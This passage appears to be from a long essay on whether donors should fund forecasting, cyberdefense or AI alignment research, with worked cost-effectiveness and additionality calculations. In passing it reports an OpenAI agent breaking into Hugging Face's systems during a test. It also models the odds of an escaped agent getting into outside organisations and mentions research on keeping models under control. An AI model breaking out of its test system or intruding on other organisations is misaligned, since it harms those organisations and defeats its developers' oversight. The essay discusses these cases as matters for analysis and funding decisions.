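A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took a position between the two. He shared Abramovitch's scepticism about the status of forecasting among effective altruists, but thought it was too early to say the work had failed. He had recently investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed regarded good forecasts as a side effect. They valued having to write a precise question, find out where colleagues disagreed and say what would change their minds. If they are right, accuracy scores miss most of the benefit, as would almost any other measure a donor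 could easily check.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* didn't always mean the same thing by forecasting. Abramovitch said he mainly meant Tetlock's style, in which many people put numbers on well-defined questions. Several defenders cited *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, as a forecast that had clearly influenced public debate. If it counts, forecasting has had more influence than Abramovitch allows. But an influential scenario can still be wrong, and he expected this one to embarrass its promoters.

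### Two complaints, two remedies

Abramovitch makes two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first, that commercial markets will pay for forecasting platforms without donors' help, is the neglectedness objection. The second, that forecasts don't change important decisions, is about what 80,000 Hours calls solvability, and it would apply just as much if nobody had ever funded forecasting.

The two complaints call for different responses. If markets already pay for forecasts, a donor can look for useful questions that markets neglect, following 80,000 Hours' argument about market gaps. If forecasts don't change decisions, paying to answer those neglected questions wastes money too. Showing that no company will forecast famines therefore addresses only the first complaint. Showing that a minister finds forecasts useful addresses only the second, and may strengthen the first, because that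 minister can pay for them. The Swift Centre's paying clients are evidence both that forecasting has value and that some of it doesn't need donations.

A forecast can change a decision if it moves the estimated probability past the point where acting is worthwhile. Suppose an aid agency can store food near a threatened region for $2 million, and doing so would prevent $10 million of harm if a famine came. Storing the food is worthwhile if the chance of famine is above 20 percent ($2 million divided by $10 million). If the agency believes the chance is 10 percent, it does nothing. With a better forecast of 30 percent, it would spend the $2 million to prevent an expected $3 million of harm, so the forecast is worth $1 million.

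Moving a forecast from 63 to 65 percent has no value here, because the agency would store the food either way. The Founders Pledge grantmaker made the same point with the same numbers, and doubted that further work on fine calibration was worth funding. Accuracy matters a lot near the thresholds where a decision would change and very little elsewhere, so a donor should find out where those thresholds are before paying for precision.

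The number of forecasters also matters less than the size of the big platforms suggests. In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions of research results, wrote that averaging people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60 percent in her data. Suppose that reduction is the most that averaging can achieve, and that individual errors are otherwise independent. With *n* forecasters, the remaining error as a share of one person's is then

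0.4 + 0.6/*n*

The 0.4 is the error that all forecasters share, so averaging can't remove it. Averaging five forecasters gives 80 percent of the possible gain, and averaging ten gives 90 percent. Abramovitch thought one could do as well by asking three smart people, and in this model three would give two thirds of the gain. The economist replied that asking a few experts for predictions is itself forecasting, and that this kind of research is how we know a few are nearly enough. She is right, but her point supports the case for past research more than the case for another large platform.

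### Does a lack of other funders mean anything?

People had already argued over the two complaints on the Effective Altruism Forum when Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme, about two years before the closure. A supporter said forecasting was neglected because hardly anyone outside effective altruism funded it. A critic replied that putting six-year-olds in racing cars is neglected too. The critic argued that donors had considered many problems over the years and kept only a few, so a field that attracted no other donors was probably less important than its supporters believed.

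The supporter partly agreed. He defined neglectedness as the gap between what the world spends and what a perfectly rational world would spend, so a field with almost no funding could be far from the ideal amount or very close to it. He accepted that the lack of outside money suggested forecasting, as then practised, was more hyped than useful, and he blamed this on how narrowly people practised it. They also disagreed about how much effective altruists were spending on forecasting, with the critic guessing about half as much as on animal welfare and the supporter guessing a tenth.

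How much the absence of funders should count depends on who would gain from the work. Start with even odds that a kind of forecasting is valuable, and suppose that if it is worthless there is a 90 percent chance that nobody pays for it. (The other 10 percent allows for fashion.) Then take two cases, with made-up numbers:

| Who would gain if the forecasts were valuable | Chance that nobody pays even so | Chance that the forecasts are valuable, given that nobody pays |
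|---|---|---|
| Trading firms, which could profit directly | 10% | 10% |
| The general public, which nobody can charge | 60% | 40% |

The critic's inference from a lack of customers to a lack of value is strong for forecasts of oil prices. It is rather weak for forecasts of whether a new law would prevent an epidemic, because valuable forecasts of that kind would often go unfunded anyway.

Intelligence agencies fit neither row. They had every reason to want better forecasts and could use the tools for free, but they dropped them. Interviews by Samotin and colleagues suggest that analysts ignored the forecasts because using them didn't help their careers and their readers didn't want numbers. The episode is therefore only weak evidence against the value of a forecast that somebody acts on. It is much stronger evidence that getting somebody to act on one is hard, and a donor should lower the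 estimated chance of success accordingly.

### Questions that markets handle badly

Prediction markets have more money than donors could ever give them, but the money is concentrated on events that end soon and interest bettors. Even a perfectly rational trader has reason to avoid a distant question. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and the true probability is 90 percent. A trader who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere should pay no more than

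$0.90 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.55

Someone who read the price as a probability would put the chance at 55 percent. A market can reduce the distortion by paying interest on the money traders put up, but it still has to attract people to questions about 2036 when they could bet on a sports match tonight.

Rare disasters are also difficult for markets to price, because traders earn little by correcting errors. If the market puts a catastrophe at 1 percent and a trader thinks the true probability is 0.1 percent, the trader can make about a cent per dollar by betting against it, before fees. Rosenberg adds that markets reward traders for hiding their reasoning, which is often what officials most need.

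Prediction markets may be worst at the forecasts policymakers want most. An official considering a rule for AI companies needs to know what would happen with and without it. A market can offer one contract on cyberattacks that counts only if the government adopts the rule, and another that counts only if it doesn't. But governments tend to adopt such rules when they already expect trouble, so the first contract could show more attacks than the second even if the rule prevents attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute prefers paying experts to estimate the effect directly because this avoids that problem. However, only one of the two futures ever happens, so nobody can score the experts' forecast for the other.

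### What cheap AI forecasts leave for donors

AI is now taking over much of the work that IARPA paid thousands of people to do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, including superforecasters, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In his reply to Abramovitch, Rosenberg wrote that on current trends AI could match the top human forecasters in roughly a year.

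One specialised system had arguably done so already. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes software from the hedge fund Bridgewater that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it did worse than the market prices, but averaging its forecasts with those prices beat the prices alone, so its forecasts contained information that the prices lacked. Its developers also worked hard on a problem that spoils many tests on past events. A search engine can return a page that someone has updated since the event, and the system then reads the answer instead of predicting it.

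A hedge fund paid for this work, and to a donor that matters as much as the work's success. Bridgewater had its own reasons to want better forecasts, and it published a technical report that others can learn from. FutureSearch, another company, also builds AI forecasters. Small developers can compete too, by building on the big AI companies' models. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers a tournament for AI forecasters that Metaculus held in autumn 2025, and concludes that when everyone has access to the best models, the software around the model makes the larger difference. That software costs little to write. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, and a grant whose only result is a more accurate forecaster is now hard to justify.

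By its last call for proposals, Coefficient had moved some way towards this view. It still offered money for more accurate AI forecasters, but applicants proposing another accuracy test had to show why ForecastBench and two similar tests weren't enough. It also invited tools that explain a forecast to a decision-maker, break a vague worry into questions that somebody can check, or measure whether an AI system asks useful questions. Its example of a question that isn't very useful was an election in which a candidate's chances move from 45 to 60 percent. The result matters to millions of people, but few of them would do anything differently because of that change in the odds.

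Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. The saving will be smaller for anyone who also has to get a forecast used. For example, a human panel might cost $5,000 per question, with another $20,000 spent on working out the right question with a ministry, getting permission to use its documents and explaining the result. If AI cuts the forecasting cost to $50, the total falls from $25,000 to $20,050, about 20 percent. Donors would then be paying almost entirely for the other work, which neither IARPA nor the National Intelligence Council was willing to keep doing.

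AI will make some of that work easier too. An AI system can draft a hundred versions of a question, answer them all and explain each answer in terms a minister understands. If officials can upload secret papers to a secure system, they may not need an outside panel. But more persuasive explanations address only one of the smaller obstacles described in the interviews. They give analysts no new reason to risk their careers on a numerical forecast, and they won't interest ministers who have already made a decision.

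The proposal to build a system that forecasts geopolitical events would have looked promising in 2021, but companies now do the same thing for profit. The project would be more likely to add something if the team already had a particular user, such as the official who decides when an aid agency moves its food. That official could say in advance which decision the forecast would inform and what probability would change it. The foundation could then check whether the forecast crossed that threshold and whether the food moved. Asking for this would take little effort, and if the official refused to name a probability, the foundation would learn before spending any money that the forecast might not affect the decision.

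The economist from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts affect the decisions people make in the field, which may provide better evidence on the general question. Donors would learn more from such a trial than from another tournament. It is a little surprising that they still need one after fifteen years of measuring how accurate forecasts are.

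## Whether the same money would do more in alignment research

Critics of grants to the hospital and forecasting teams want the foundation to fund alignment research instead, which is good advice only if the next dollar does more there. They mostly assume that alignment is short of money. That was a safe assumption in 2021, but by late 2026 AI companies, governments and some very rich donors were all funding safety research. A grantmaker therefore has to ask who else would fund an alignment proposal, just as with a cyberdefense proposal.

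### Who already pays for alignment research

AI companies probably spend the most on AI safety, though they publish little about it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing for research, 6 percent would be $600 million, slightly more than the thirteen funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025.

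The estimate is rough because it covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety work. Safety is also a wider category than alignment, and the estimate leaves out salaries. Headcounts suggest a much smaller effort. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Both figures could be right, since a few hundred researchers can use a great deal of computing power.

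The companies give outsiders far less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with some philanthropies, have supported a fund for outside safety research since late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at just over $10 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to the filing for its public offering. The fund is less than 0.01% of that, so Anthropic could easily pay for much more outside research. Since it hasn't, a donor who supports independent researchers is probably not displacing much of Anthropic's money, although the company might do the same research itself a year later.

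Governments have taken up some of the work too. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, which developed ways to keep a model under control even if it tries to get around its operators' precautions. The UK AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. National AI safety institutes also use a hacking benchmark that Coefficient funded. In both cases, a small grant seems to have led to public spending, as cyberdefense funders hope theirs will, so alignment funders now also have to consider whether a government would pay for the work.

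The formula for counting other people's money, w/(D + qG), also applies to alignment research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that donors give it $500 million a year and AI companies spend $2 billion on safety. If a tenth of the company money buys the same kind of work as a donor's grant, the next dollar is worth about 71 percent of what it would be worth if we counted only the donors' money. If half of the company money does, the figure is about 33 percent.

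The right fraction depends on the project. A company that sells a model wants it to follow instructions and to refuse to help criminals, so a grant for that work mostly duplicates what the company would do anyway. A grant for an outside test of the company's claims would duplicate less, because people would have reason to distrust a test that the company had paid for.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds both alignment research and cyberdefense and looks for gaps in each. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba accepts that AI companies already invest substantial resources in model safety, and wants to support independent evaluators, public systems for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment science that helps the whole field. Similarly, in cyberdefense, he argues that large companies can protect themselves, and the foundation plans to help institutions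 with fewer resources. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, so he may overstate how much the companies do for safety. But looking for gaps within each field is more sensible than treating one field as well funded and the other as neglected.

### What outside donors can add

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) contains the strongest public claim that AI safety has room for more money. Coefficient wrote that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are "2-5x as cost-effective" as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner.

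Coefficient gave four reasons. Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, for example at conservative groups working on AI policy. Many organisations, especially in policy, need a wider range of funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European funders. A field with one dominant funder shares that funder's blind spots, and Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety work. Finally, it thought the field received too little money for the size of the risk.

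The first two reasons are mainly about politics, so they support funding AI policy groups more than alignment labs. A donor could accept the whole claim and still give nothing to alignment research. Coefficient also published no calculation behind the multiple. The claim may still be right, but Coefficient was looking for donors when it made it, and invited people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It also made the claim in October 2025, before most of the new money arrived.

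Some of the multiple may come from matching. Several of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from somebody else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. To see what that is worth, let Good Ventures' last dollar do 1 unit of good elsewhere, and let a dollar do *x* units at the grantee. The outside donor adds *x*. Good Ventures then moves a dollar from its last grant to this one, which adds *x* − 1. The total is

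2*x* − 1

The outside donor's dollar does twice as much good as Good Ventures' last dollar if the grantee is 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' last grant, and five times as much if the grantee is three times as good. If the grantee is only as good as that last grant, the match adds nothing.

A donor may also fund something Good Ventures would have funded anyway. The gift then frees a dollar for Good Ventures' marginal grant, so it is worth 1, the value of a dollar in that grant, however good the lab is. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving described its traditional method as trying to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. A small donor who tops up a lab that Coefficient already funds generously should therefore expect to do about as much good as Coefficient's marginal dollar, which may not go to alignment.

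### More money than people to spend it

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The Next Web's reporting had suggested that $1 billion was the most it would grant for AI safety this year. Some of these commitments will pay out over several years, so the 2026 figures overstate what grantees can spend in 2026.

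Technical research accounts for much of this growth. Coefficient Giving gave $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In 2026 it approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

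The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give much more. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, a tax filing valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States. It gave away only about $41 million that year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. One percent of its assets would nearly equal the $1.85 billion expected from all philanthropic AI safety funders in 2026. But its assets are almost entirely a stake in OpenAI, and it also funds disease research and other causes. Zaremba put its long-term plans at $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences together, and AI resilience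 includes biosecurity, cyberdefense and the effects of AI on young people.

Anthropic's public offering may create another group of donors, because its founders and staff can sell publicly traded shares more easily than private ones. Nobody knows yet how much they will give, when, or to which causes. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy but says its size and timing are unclear.

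People currently seem scarcer than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from spring 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that very few people could find and vet projects. The grantmaker estimated that a new hire at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

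A commenter on the post found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient couldn't just fund them. The grantmaker gave four possible reasons: an organisation might be limiting how much it took from Coefficient, it might do some good with the money but less than other grantees would, it might have expanded its plans since its last grant, or it might still be waiting for a review. Only the last two involve a shortage of grantmakers. If an organisation is limiting its dependence on Coefficient, an outside donor can help immediately without much expertise.

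Founders are also scarce. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. Coefficient later wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time was the main limit on its own growth. It still expects to reject many good proposals, so money still matters.

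All this weakens the neglectedness objection. If Coefficient's grants were the whole field and returns were logarithmic, the sixfold growth since 2024 would have cut the value of the next dollar to a sixth of what it was. Better AI models have offset some of that fall by making alignment experiments more productive, but to offset all of it they would have to make the work six times as valuable. And if the extra money would go unspent for a year for lack of a grantmaker, a cyberdefense team that can start immediately has an advantage that the spending totals don't show.

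Scarce staff time can also count against cyberdefense, because those proposals take time to investigate too. Suppose a foundation spends 1,500 hours a year on grants and gives away $30 million, or $20,000 an hour. If it spends 100 hours investigating an unfamiliar hospital cyberdefense project, it delays $2 million of other grants. A $5 million project might be worth that delay, but a $200,000 project almost certainly wouldn't be, unless somebody outside the foundation could assess it.

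New money is also reaching the parts of cyberdefense that looked neglected. In September 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to help people who protect essential services, through subsidised access to its security tools, training, technical support and partnerships. Much of that is presumably a discount on OpenAI's own products. But the training and support are close to what small utilities lacked, so a donor who wants to fund the same things should find out where OpenAI plans to offer them.

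### Protecting AI developers and protecting everyone else

A neglected field can still be a poor choice for funding if success there does little to prevent a catastrophe. The 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote rated cyberdefense and forecasting two out of three for importance, and rated alignment problems such as honesty three. It gave cyberdefense only two because reckless groups that can't steal a powerful model may be able to build one.

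Hendrycks and his co-author repeated the 2021 argument about hijacked models, and added that cyberattacks would be among the fastest ways for a superintelligent system to affect the world. They also made a longer argument, in which large automated attacks push great powers towards conflict, which pushes them to build dangerous AI weapons. The argument about war is much weaker than the one about hijacking because it has more steps, any of which could fail.

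They also listed several criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that a powerful model is about equally safe or unsafe no matter who controls it, so protecting it from theft achieves little. This is plausible for a model with dangerous goals of its own, since even a careful company may fail to control it, but much less plausible for a well-behaved model, since a thief could remove its safeguards and use it to design a weapon.

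A harder criticism to answer is that securing particular AI models may be necessary, but better security in general doesn't help prevent an AI catastrophe. If the critics are right, most of the grants discussed so far, for hospitals, water utilities and volunteer programmers, are poor AI safety grants even if nobody else would pay for them.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that they are partly wrong. During a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Hugging Face is a separate organisation, so its ordinary security was one of the outside world's defences against a misbehaving AI system.

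General security is an expensive way to contain an AI agent that might escape its developer. If an escaped agent can try 1,000 organisations, each with an independent 1 percent chance of letting it in, it will almost certainly get in somewhere. Even if an enormous programme halved the chance at every organisation, the agent would still have a 99.3 percent chance of finding a way in. But if the agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping from the developer's own test system in the first place, halving that chance halves the danger.

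The comparison changes if the attacker needs a particular target. An attacker who wants to cut off a country's electricity has to break into the systems that run it, so securing those systems better directly reduces the danger. Whether this counts as preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how bad the donor thinks a long blackout could become. A donor who cares about any disaster that kills millions will value this work more than one who cares only about human extinction.

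There is therefore a stronger case for spending safety money on security for AI developers, but they are among the richest companies in the world, and a company with $131 billion can buy its own firewalls. Donors still have a role because developers have too little reason to protect their models. A developer whose model is stolen loses a valuable product, but the people the thief attacks with it may lose far more. Donors can pay for work that no single developer would fund or publish. Coefficient Giving, for example, has supported research at RAND and the Center for New American Security on how thieves might steal a model and on controls built into computer chips. Coefficient's staff also said that they lacked good applications in security for AI developers, among other areas, so the main shortage there may be of founders.

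Cyberdefense tools can also help attackers. Another of the listed criticisms is that funding cyberdefense does good only if it strongly discourages research that improves the ability to attack. Hendrycks and his co-author limited their agenda to defensive tools and explicitly excluded automated systems that probe software for weaknesses. By that standard, much of what DARPA and the AI companies have funded since 2023 wouldn't qualify, and neither would the half of the $5 million patching grant that pays for finding flaws. AI companies now offer similar tools anyway, so one more grant adds less danger than it would have in 2022, but also less benefit.

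### Whether forecasting must clear a higher bar

People had a similar argument about the importance of forecasting after Abramovitch's post. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that Rosenberg's defence of the Forecasting Research Institute would be nearly empty without its AI examples. They concluded that people should treat such forecasting as a branch of AI safety and judge it against everything else AI safety money could buy, a much higher standard.

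Rosenberg largely agreed. He replied that most of the institute's funding had gone to forecasting AI or automating forecasting, and that comparing this funding with other AI grants seemed broadly correct. But he argued that measuring AI's progress, risks and benefits deserves its own share of the budget, alongside technical safety research, governance and field-building, because it helps people in those fields decide what to do.

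He is right that measurement can help every other part of the field. If donors spend $1 billion a year on AI safety, a $2 million forecasting project pays for itself by making that money 0.2 percent more effective. But this requires donors to change how they spend some of the money because of the forecasts, for instance when a foundation drops one research programme and expands another. A foundation can check its own records for such changes more easily than a ministry can.

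Measurement deserves some share of the budget, but not necessarily the next dollar. Other measurement projects already receive a lot of money. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities and the computing power behind them. A forecasting team would have to explain what decision-makers would learn from it that they couldn't learn from Epoch's data.

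Forecasting tools also carry risks that a simple measurement project doesn't. Hendrycks and his co-author quote critics who worried that better prediction might make AI systems more capable in general, and that people who rely on forecasts may feel safe from rare disasters that the forecasts miss. The second worry seems more serious for AI safety, because the purpose of the work is to prevent rare disasters.

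The commenter's standard can change over time, though. A forecasting grant has to be more valuable than the last AI safety grant the foundation would otherwise make, and that last grant becomes less valuable as donors fund the best projects. A proposal that deserved rejection in 2024 could therefore deserve funding in 2027, even if it hasn't improved.

### The break-even rule

A grantmaker can combine these considerations in one comparison. Let *C* be the good that a fully additional dollar does in cyberdefense, and *A* the good that a fully additional dollar does in alignment. Let *c* and *a* be the fractions of each grant's value that remain after allowing for what others would have paid. Cyberdefense is the better choice if

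*c* × *C* > *a* × *A*, or equivalently *C*/*A* > *a*/*c*

Each dollar of the patching grant added about $0.90 to patching, including a speculative $0.30 from other funders. If the alignment grant is fully additional, the patching grant matches it only if a dollar of patching is worth 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as much as a dollar of alignment research. Without the $0.30, the figure is about 1.7.

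Alignment grants aren't always fully additional, so the table tries other values.

| What the cyberdefense grant adds per dollar | Alignment grant adds 1.0 | Alignment grant adds 0.7 | Alignment grant adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

(Each entry is how many times as valuable a fully additional dollar of cyberdefense must be, compared with one of alignment research, for the two grants to tie.)

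An objector who compares an additionality of 0.3 for cyberdefense with 1.0 for alignment is using the pair of values in the table that most favours the objection. The comparison needs realistic estimates for both. If alignment money would also wait a year for a grantmaker and lose a fifth of its value, even a fully additional alignment grant counts as only 0.8, and the patching grant does more good if patching is worth at least 0.9 times as much per dollar as alignment research.

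None of the entries is very large, but reasonable people disagree about *C*/*A* by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a grantmaker believes that a dollar of alignment research does ten times as much to prevent catastrophe as a dollar of patching. Even if only 0.2 of the alignment grant is additional, it does 2 units of good per dollar, against 0.9 for the patching grant. If the grantmaker instead thinks the two are about equally valuable, the same figures favour patching by more than four to one. In both cases, the choice depends more on the estimate of importance than on any plausible correction to the 0.9.
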